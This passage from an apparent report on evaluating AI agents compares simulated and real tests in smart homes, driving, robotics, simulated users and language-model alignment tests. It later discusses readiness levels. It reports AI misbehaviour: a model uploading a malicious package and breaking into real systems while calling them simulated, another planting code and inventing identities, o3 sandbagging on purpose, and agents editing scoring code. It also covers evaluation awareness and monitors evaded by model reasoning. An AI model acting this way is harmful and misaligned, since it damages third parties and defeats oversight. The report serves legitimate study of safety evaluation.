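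Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a light that stays on for a fraction of a second harms nobody. The same commands can switch off a heater on a smart plug, where the agent may have only the reported state to rely on. Delays can also be much longer. When somebody switched on a television by other means, the home's software kept reporting the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases with the clearest timing.

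A safety claim about an agent's actions therefore has to include when and where somebody checks the result. Timing also matters for the payment gate, because a bank may accept an instruction well before the money arrives. An early check could report a payment that later fails, and a check at the end of the day could miss an account that was briefly overdrawn at noon.

The pattern was similar when an AI agent chose the commands. One planning agent followed the intended scenario in all 32 physical trials. In 12 of them, the camera showed the wrong state shortly after the command, but every light was right once it had settled. A second agent followed the scenario in only 23 of 32 trials, below the 80 per cent the researchers had required in advance, so they did not calculate a false clearance rate for it. When the researchers switched the same agent program to a different model and provider,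 it followed every scenario in simulated runs. Matched tests depend on the agent following the scenario, because a simulated trial and a real one are not the same case if the agent acts differently in them.

### Forecasting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They used 586 trials from nine sessions to build a risk profile with a separate failure rate for each combination of property, type of action and route from command to device. If k of n passes in a group had failed, they estimated the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1), so a group with no failures in ten passes had a risk of 4.5 per cent. They then fixed the profile and tested it on a route they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches a lamp. The passes for this test came from a software-only version of the home with virtual devices.

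The researchers scored each forecast by the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Three sessions in natural light | Eight sessions with controlled curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1 per cent risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by route and delay, whatever the property | 0.162 | 0.200 |
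| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Table of delays measured for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The risk profile beat the forecast that ignored the property in all eleven sessions. This supports the claim that false clearances in this home followed a pattern that carried over to a new route. The support is weaker than eleven independent sessions would provide, because the eight later sessions took place on one day and six of them produced identical results in all twelve trials. The table of delays beat the profile in seven of those eight sessions, so while conditions stay the same, a homeowner would do better to measure each device. The researchers hypothesize that the profile may be more useful when conditions change.

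A second simulator, S5-HES, did not help. The researchers compared its results with 160 of the stored physical results. The two simulators agreed on every trial for which both produced a result, including 21 in which the camera had shown a light in the wrong state. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the rate of false clearances on camera from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent, but only because S5-HES works in steps of a tenth of a second and could not assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the simulators made the same errors, which only the physical measurements revealed.

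All the evidence about prediction comes from 132 trials on one route in one home. The researchers repeated the basic audit in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials) and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. The relays there report a new state only after the device confirms it, so the software could not report it too early. But the cameras at both sites were too slow to time events within a second, so these trials neither confirm nor rule out the brief failures. The physical tests covered only lights and a few low-risk devices, so they don't show how often a lock or a heater would fail.

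### Simulated and real runs at a California test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison for a self-driving car. They built a detailed simulation of GoMentum Station, a test track in California, and ran one scenario in the simulation and on the real track. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

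The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping and how long she hesitated. About 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers chose seven versions and ran each several times on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
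| Safe, but similar to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar to other safe versions | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that repeated a simulated failure, 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. This shows that simulation can be an efficient way to find failures, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs. To rely on a simulated pass, a developer would need to know how often the car is also safe on the track. It was safe in 14 of the 15 runs that repeated a pass, or 93.3 per cent. The one unsafe run gives a false clearance rate of 6.7 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the rate could be as high as 28 per cent. Neither the failure result nor the pass result applies to ordinary driving, because the researchers deliberately chose several versions close to failure.

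In the false clearance, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car had a near miss, coming within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The simulated distance was a poor warning of this, since one of the versions the researchers considered clearly safe had a smaller distance, 5.45 metres. The simulated failures at slightly different timings were a better warning.

Some of the disagreement came from the track rather than the simulator. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone had to press a button at the end of a countdown, and satellite positioning errors could shift the car's starting point. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded on the track into the simulator. The simulated and real paths looked broadly alike, but at the worst point they still differed by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines metres and seconds. Five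 simulations with identical settings also differed. One simulated pass and one track run are therefore a poor basis for a claim about even a single scenario.

### Learned world models as test environments

The simulators in these experiments use rules and models that engineers wrote. A learned world model is a generative AI system, trained on recordings, that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Developers can run a robot's control program, called a policy, inside the predicted video, so they don't have to model every object by hand.

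These world models seem fairly good at comparing policies. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. Its world model ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately on familiar tasks, but predicted success rates that were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly higher scores in its model than in reality. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they really were, although each policy had only five real attempts at each task.

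Since the bias can go in either direction, no standard correction will turn a simulated success rate into a real one. A developer can estimate the bias from matched trials, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the correction holds only for the policies and conditions in those trials. The size of the error may also depend on how good the policy is. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which are the ones safety testers most need to catch. That comparison used a conventional simulator as its reference, so the error relative to a real robot could differ.

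A simulation can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still produce many false clearances. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies, each on the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that the model separates good policies from bad ones, but it doesn't show that the model correctly predicted which sessions would fail. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of the 90 sessions in the real world and in a different 30 in simulation. The two success rates match, but 30 of the 60 simulated passes are false clearances.

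Researchers can also use world models to find possible failures to look for. The Google DeepMind researchers edited hazards into pictures of a tabletop, ran policies in the resulting simulated scenes, and reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on real robots. Each reproduced example supports the claim that the unsafe behaviour can occur, however inaccurate the world model's estimates of the policies' success rates are.

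A policy's actions change what it sees next, and a test that ignores this can be badly misleading. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a motorised endoscope controller that combined two existing skills, steering towards a target and moving forward. It appeared to work on replayed recordings, but on the physical device it completed none of 16 attempts, and the operators had to make an emergency stop every time. It typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds, and the recordings contained none of the situations its own movements created. Later versions, which learned from physical trials, succeeded in up to 17 of 21 attempts.

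### A five-level ladder for world models

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence that developers should supply before anyone accepts a world model's verdicts. A model must meet each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers have to show | Done so far for two driving models |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Measured |
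| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to suitably different futures | Measured |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the system refuses to judge anything else | Only the time limit, and not against reality |
| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the world model or the policy caused a failure | Proposed only |
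| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, success in the model predicts success in reality | Proposed only |

Suppose a driving policy turns left to avoid a cyclist. A model that meets only L0 might show a beautiful street but have the car continue straight. At L1 the car turns left, but perhaps more sharply than a real car could. L2 requires the turn to be realistic in the conditions the developers have declared, such as dry city streets for the next three seconds. If the car then hits the cyclist, L3 evidence would show whether the policy steered badly or the model moved the cyclist in an impossible way. Only L4 tests whether policies that avoid cyclists in simulation also do so on real roads.

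Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Vista produced the better images. It scored 151.3 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, and Epona scored 159.4. On a measure that gives more weight to motion, Vista led by 51.6 to 86.1. But when the researchers commanded specific manoeuvres in 400 clips, Epona carried out the right one 54 per cent of the time and Vista only 33 per cent. Guessing among the eight manoeuvres would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

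Epona also followed the commanded path more closely, with an average error of 2.35 metres compared with Vista's 4.56. Its average error stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's. Vista was therefore the worse model for testing a driving policy, even though its images were more realistic.

A comparison of two models is too small to show how often image quality and control diverge. The models also differ in design, size and training data, and the researchers scored Vista on existing videos but generated Epona's themselves. Still, one clear reversal is enough to show that image quality cannot stand in for the higher levels. Although Epona did better than Vista, its car ended up within three metres of the commanded position in only 28 per cent of clips, so a policy tested in Epona would often face the consequences of actions it had not taken.

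The time limits are also weaker evidence than L2 requires, because the researchers compared each path with the command rather than with a real car's motion. L4 requires a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which can be high even when many individual passes are false. Zhan and colleagues present their audit as a stricter way to meet L4 because it compares verdicts case by case for each property. But they have applied it only to conventional simulators, so it is unknown whether a learned world model would pass.

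### Simulated users and the people they stand for

Some tests simulate people as well as equipment. A language model can play the customer who talks to a company's agent, or the manager who approves its purchases. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) checked how well such simulated users predict how much effort a task requires from people. They used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100, including mental demand and frustration.

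The researchers assigned 162 people to write e-mails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did three versions of their task: a baseline, one that was inherently more complex, and one that was badly presented. In the badly presented shop, for example, product names appeared only when the user pointed at a picture. An AI agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks under four kinds of instruction. Its ratings were closest to people's when it took on a human persona and carried out the task.

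With those instructions, the correlation between the agent's ratings and people's reached 0.834 on the chatbot task. That figure combines all six scales, so part of it could come merely from rating a chat as more mentally than physically demanding. The agent also correctly rated both altered versions of every task as harder than the baseline, but it was less accurate about which of the two was harder. The table gives average totals out of 600.

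| Task | Rated by | More complex version | Badly presented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | People | 318 | 308 |
| E-mail | Agent | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Agent | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Agent | 138 | 133 |

The agent ranked the two versions of both the e-mail task and the website task in the opposite order from people, under all four kinds of instruction. The website result is more convincing because people's ratings of the two e-mail versions did not differ significantly. A company that followed the agent's advice on the two shops would have picked the one that people found harder. The agent's written explanations never mentioned the hidden product names, which may partly explain the reversal.

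When Kuo and colleagues repeated the e-mail task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, both models also reversed the order. Agreement among the three models therefore did not show that they were right about people, although the repeat covered only the weaker of the two reversals. The averages also hide differences between individuals, since 11 of the 54 people who used the website agreed with the agent's order. The researchers do not propose to replace user studies. They advise caution when using an agent to compare two variants of a design, and consider it more reliable for comparing a changed design with its own baseline.

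Wang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* that a test with one simulated participant supports claims only about that participant, unless evidence from real people or other simulated participants supports a broader conclusion. A simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is, while one who takes everything too literally can make it look less reliable. If the same family of models plays both the agent and the user, the two may share knowledge and biases.

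To detect this, Wang and colleagues propose replacing the simulated person with one who behaves differently while keeping the agent and the rest of the test fixed. If the ranking of the agents changes, or an agent goes from better than the baseline to worse, testers must report it. The proposal is part of their design for a "living lab", a long-running test facility that real users help to shape. They specify the method but have no experimental results yet, and their examples are invented. Even if tests with two different simulated people led to the same conclusion, it could be wrong for real people, just as the results from both smart-home simulators were wrong for real lights.

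How much this matters depends on the claim. A developer can use a simulated manager to test whether the payment gate waits for approval before releasing $5,000, because the gate should wait whoever the manager is. A claim that managers will notice a fraudulent invoice among 40 genuine ones is about people's attention, so the developer would have to test it with real managers.

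## Tests of language models in artificial scenarios

Unlike the smart lights and the test car, a language model may detect that a situation is invented, because its training data includes descriptions of evaluations and because test scenarios often look contrived. If it then acts differently, the result shows how it behaves in tests and may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Developers still need invented scenarios because they can't wait for a model to sabotage a project before deciding whether to release it, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model under test works as a research assistant at an AI company, while another language model writes the user's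 messages and makes up all tool results. In some tasks, such as generating training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, the assistant could sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage by any of four models, including GPT-5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5.

If a model recognizes that it is in a test, the result could be distorted in either direction. The model might behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it expects no real consequences. To judge how serious this is, we need to know whether a model can tell that it is in a test, whether it says so, and whether it acts differently as a result. People often cite evidence about one of these questions as if it answered the others.

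### How well models tell tests from real use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. Guessing would give 0.5.

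Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. They also found two weaknesses in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit GPT-4.1, and this choice could lower another model's AUC by as much as 0.08. The ratings also depended on which model had written the real conversations, and every model rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Part of what looks like recognition of tests is therefore a response to writing style.

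A model may recognise a test from the task or from the simulated environment around it. To check the environment separately, Souly and colleagues took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and reran them in their simulated environment. When they showed models a real transcript beside a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use. Since the simulated tools and users were fairly convincing, the tasks themselves probably aroused suspicion. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for high-stakes work that models do not yet do. They add that the same tasks would arouse the same suspicion in real use, so the test would still be representative.

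### What models write about being tested

Many models write a chain of thought, a record of intermediate reasoning, before they act. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to recognise tests with what it wrote in its chain of thought. Separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. Monitoring software searched the original reasoning for statements that the situation was an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It also searched for "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

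| Measure | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

GPT-5.2 could identify every test for cheating, but it wrote that it was in an alignment test in about one in 80 of them. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test. The first row is also limited, because the copies were answering a direct question about a finished transcript. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is a test does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt.

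Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of six openly available models. They used a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity by how far it points in a chosen direction. They found the direction by comparing prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" with others that mentioned an AI evaluator. In every model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers contained such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. Benchmark questions and chats differ in subject and style, so the probe may have detected some of those differences as well as a representation of being tested.

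Some models now often remark on being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between early and late versions of a model in one training run. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the remarks were so frequent. But a change in their number may reflect only a change in phrasing. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and to how the model worded them.

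### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test, say so, and still behave as it would have otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often models comply with requests when they think they are being observed and when they think they are not. The gap was more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. However, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the scenario, so an average across many models is little help in judging a particular test.

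To show that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to alter that recognition while keeping the task the same. One method is steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarks about being tested. The steered model was more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that recognizing the tests had made the model look safer than it was.

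Steering can have side effects. When Heidari and colleagues steered strongly, one model returned empty answers at some settings. Researchers therefore need to check that a change in behaviour comes from the model's altered recognition of tests and not from general damage. One way to check is to train a model to react to tests in a known way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering it towards "deployment" reduced the hints. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not show how often ordinary models have such a habit.

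### Real systems that models took for simulations

Researchers can also change how real the scenario looks. Anthropic did this after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models to find secret information on a target computer and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its September assessment added a fourth and described experiments on the first three.

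In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

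One reason for the change was that the model could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result in isolation, the copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.

The investigators then edited the text before the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and had the model continue from there many times. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and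 even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of continuations.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about whether it had permission than to evidence that its target was real. The model had written that the target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's system in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only realism would have missed this effect. All these percentages apply to transcripts in which an attack was already under way or close, so they do not show how often a model would begin one.

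The incidents make harmful behaviour in a simulation harder to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated when it wasn't, so a developer has less reason to dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model correctly wrote the same thing. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated something in the scenario as fake. Anthropic can't say how far these rates apply outside the simulation, partly because the test software was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

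A test's safety also cannot depend on what the model believes. The testers had told the models that they were offline, but only a network that was actually isolated would have contained them. Such behaviour can also occur without a mistaken belief that the internet is unreachable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions on real systems.

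### Tests built from real conversations

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described production evaluations, which remove the last reply from a real conversation with an existing model and have a new model write another. Williams and colleagues extended the method to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A grading model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. After each release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model.

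The rewritten conversations looked much more natural than conventional tests. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of them as tests, close to the 5.38 per cent for real conversations.

The forecasts were useful but uneven:

- When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Forecasts from OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts were right in seven.
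- Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.
- The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release, so a forecast that nothing would change might also correlate strongly. Williams and colleagues compared their method with that forecast for GPT-5.4. Their method was better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. However, it had a smaller error in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, which are the cases where a developer would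 most want a warning.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A harder problem to fix is that the same grader counted misbehaviour before and after release, so if it missed a subtle kind of deception both times, the forecast would look accurate. The figures show how well the method predicts the grader's count. They also exclude business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

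A rewritten conversation still contains traces of the older model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that these traces affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

Agents are harder to test this way because the result of a command depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent without these aids.

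Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so outside researchers could use public data for a rough independent check.

Ordinary conversations are a poor place to look for very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, although models recognise those tests most easily.

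### Reading logs as well as scores

Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching transcripts, because a score for solving the exercise would not have revealed them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) argues for this practice and recommends that evaluators examine what an agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader judged it, as well as whether the agent passed.

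Test scores have both overstated and understated what models can do. Some agents found the answers to cybersecurity exercises on blogs, and others changed the scoring code to report success. But OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well at physics and should answer incorrectly on purpose. A final score can also hide harm, because a coding agent that makes a minor syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project may both receive a fail.

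Kirgis and colleagues applied their approach to τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate, by nearly 50 per cent, how often agents completed a task in all five attempts. They also found failures in the logs that the score did not reflect and that would probably be catastrophic in real use.

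Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut and some differences never affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. They accept that log analysis is imperfect and do not claim that it is sufficient.

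In the September assessment, Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. One of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed. But in the incident involving an unreleased research model, the same system detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused. An evaluator should therefore examine the actions both with and without the model's explanation.

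### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra support

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of artificial test of one model, which makes it useful for sorting the claims such tests can support. In one test, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so nothing real was at risk. Astra planted malicious code in simulated open-source software and invented identities to deceive its developers. This supports the existence claim that the model can behave this way in such a scenario. AISI does not yet know whether Astra would do the same if it believed the targets were real, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be simulated. That doubt is a poor reason to dismiss the result after the Claude incidents.

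Comparisons are most reliable when only one thing changes. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. The model and the simulator were the same, so it is reasonable to conclude that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in this scenario.

Comparing two models is riskier, because one may recognise the test more often than the other. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. The gap is too large to be chance. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it could not check whether it mentioned being tested as often. Apollo concluded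 that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' coding work is better evidence for comparing Astra with Sol. Both models continued the same 54,218 tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval. Here too, Astra mentioned being tested in more of the tasks, 9.6 per cent compared with Sol's 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53 to 57 per cent fewer flags. Remarks about testing therefore don't explain the difference, although models recognising tests without mentioning it still could.

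In the same simulation, Astra's estimated rate of serious misbehaviour was 0.063 per cent, or about one task in 1,600. This estimate covers work by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety among outside users. A claim about how often serious misbehaviour occurs in real use would need a count from use after release, like the one Williams and colleagues obtained for GPT-5.4, and a check of how many cases the monitor misses. That check matters more for Astra than for earlier models because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

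## Technology readiness levels as evidence about governance mechanisms

Funders and policymakers comparing many technologies often want a single number, usually a technology readiness level (TRL), which rates a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. Researchers have begun to rate AI governance mechanisms in a similar way. A TRL records how complete a technology is and in what setting it has been demonstrated. It doesn't specify a safety property or a failure rate, so the evidence of safety can differ greatly between two mechanisms at the same level.

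### From basic principles to flight

NASA developed the technology readiness level (TRL) scale in the 1970s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that NASA wanted to settle disagreements between researchers and mission planners about what counted as proof that a technology was ready. NASA published a seven-level version in 1989 and the nine-level version in 1995. The US Department of Defense has required TRLs in all new procurement programmes since 2001. EU-funded projects began using the scale in 2012, according to EURAXESS, a European Commission service for researchers. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) describes how the scale changed as it became a tool of EU innovation policy.

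| TRL | What NASA's definition requires | What this could mean for the payment gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody has observed and reported the basic principles | Researchers report that outside software can refuse an AI agent's requests |
| 2 | Somebody has formulated a concept or application | The designers write the design document |
| 3 | Analysis or experiment shows that the critical function can work | A mathematician proves a property of the approval rule |
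| 4 | Components work in a laboratory environment | The approval rule and the log pass their developers' tests |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The approval rule and the log handle realistic requests |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system works in a relevant environment | An agent, the gate and a stand-in for the bank handle realistic requests together |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works in an operational environment | One firm tries the gate on real purchases |
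| 8 | The actual system is complete and has qualified through tests and demonstrations | The finished gate passes the firm's acceptance tests |
| 9 | The actual system has succeeded in real missions | The gate has handled the firm's purchases successfully for a year |

The definitions of levels 4 to 7 depend heavily on three words for the test environment: laboratory, relevant and operational.

### When an invented marketplace counts as relevant

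A test in an artificial environment can be a good one. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about new valves for a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency. The valves were at level 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, but engineers could quickly raise them to level 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber. This works because deep-sea pressure is known, and engineers can use a gauge to check whether the chamber has reproduced it.

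The payment gate's environment includes dishonest suppliers and hurried managers, and no instrument measures those. Suppose the developers have run their agent 2,000 times in the invented marketplace, with the gate connected to a simulated bank. The gate is at level 4 if they call the marketplace a laboratory, and at level 6 if they call it a relevant environment because it has shops, prices and some hostile text. They might claim level 7 if they sent the same invented requests through the company's live installation. Either claim would raise the rating, though the developers would have learned nothing new about real suppliers.

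NASA's short definitions of the technology readiness levels (TRLs) leave room for disagreement about whether simulation is enough evidence. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described review meetings where everyone had read the definitions but understood them differently. One reviewer would ask for a specific test, and another would reply that "we can just do a simulation". The TRL scale also has no step for checking whether success in simulation predicts success in reality, which is the last step of the ladder that Oefinger and colleagues proposed for world models.

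More detailed criteria would help. *Level of Scientific Readiness with Ternary Data Types* (2024) reproduces a longer NASA table that describes hardware and software separately and gives exit criteria, such as a peer-reviewed publication for level 1. The payment gate's owner could write a similar criterion for level 6, such as 300 matched pairs of simulated and real requests with no false clearances. Meeting it would support only a rough bound on the false clearance rate, but it would give reviewers a shared test.

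A rating also applies only to one configuration in one environment. Under NASA's guidance, a component is at level 9 only if it has operated in an identical configuration and environment. An identical unit in a different configuration drops to level 5, even if the environment is the same. A company that applied this rule strictly would have to reconsider the gate's rating whenever it changed the agent's model or started buying from a new kind of supplier. The matter is not fully settled even at NASA, where one interviewee asked whether replacing a single part lowers a level 9 vehicle's rating, although the written guidance suggests that it does.

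*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) shows how much a readiness rating can depend on the setting. The researchers tested sixteen existing language-processing tools, including spaCy, on aircraft maintenance records from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Without special training for the task, the tools scored so badly that the researchers rated them all at level 1 or 2. It was sensible to rate the tools for their intended use, but NASA's definitions reserve those levels for ideas that nobody has yet shown to work. The researchers also lowered ratings for tools that were outdated or poorly documented. A reader who saw only "TRL 2" could not tell whether a tool was inaccurate, hard to install or still an idea.

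### Optimistic raters and missing connections

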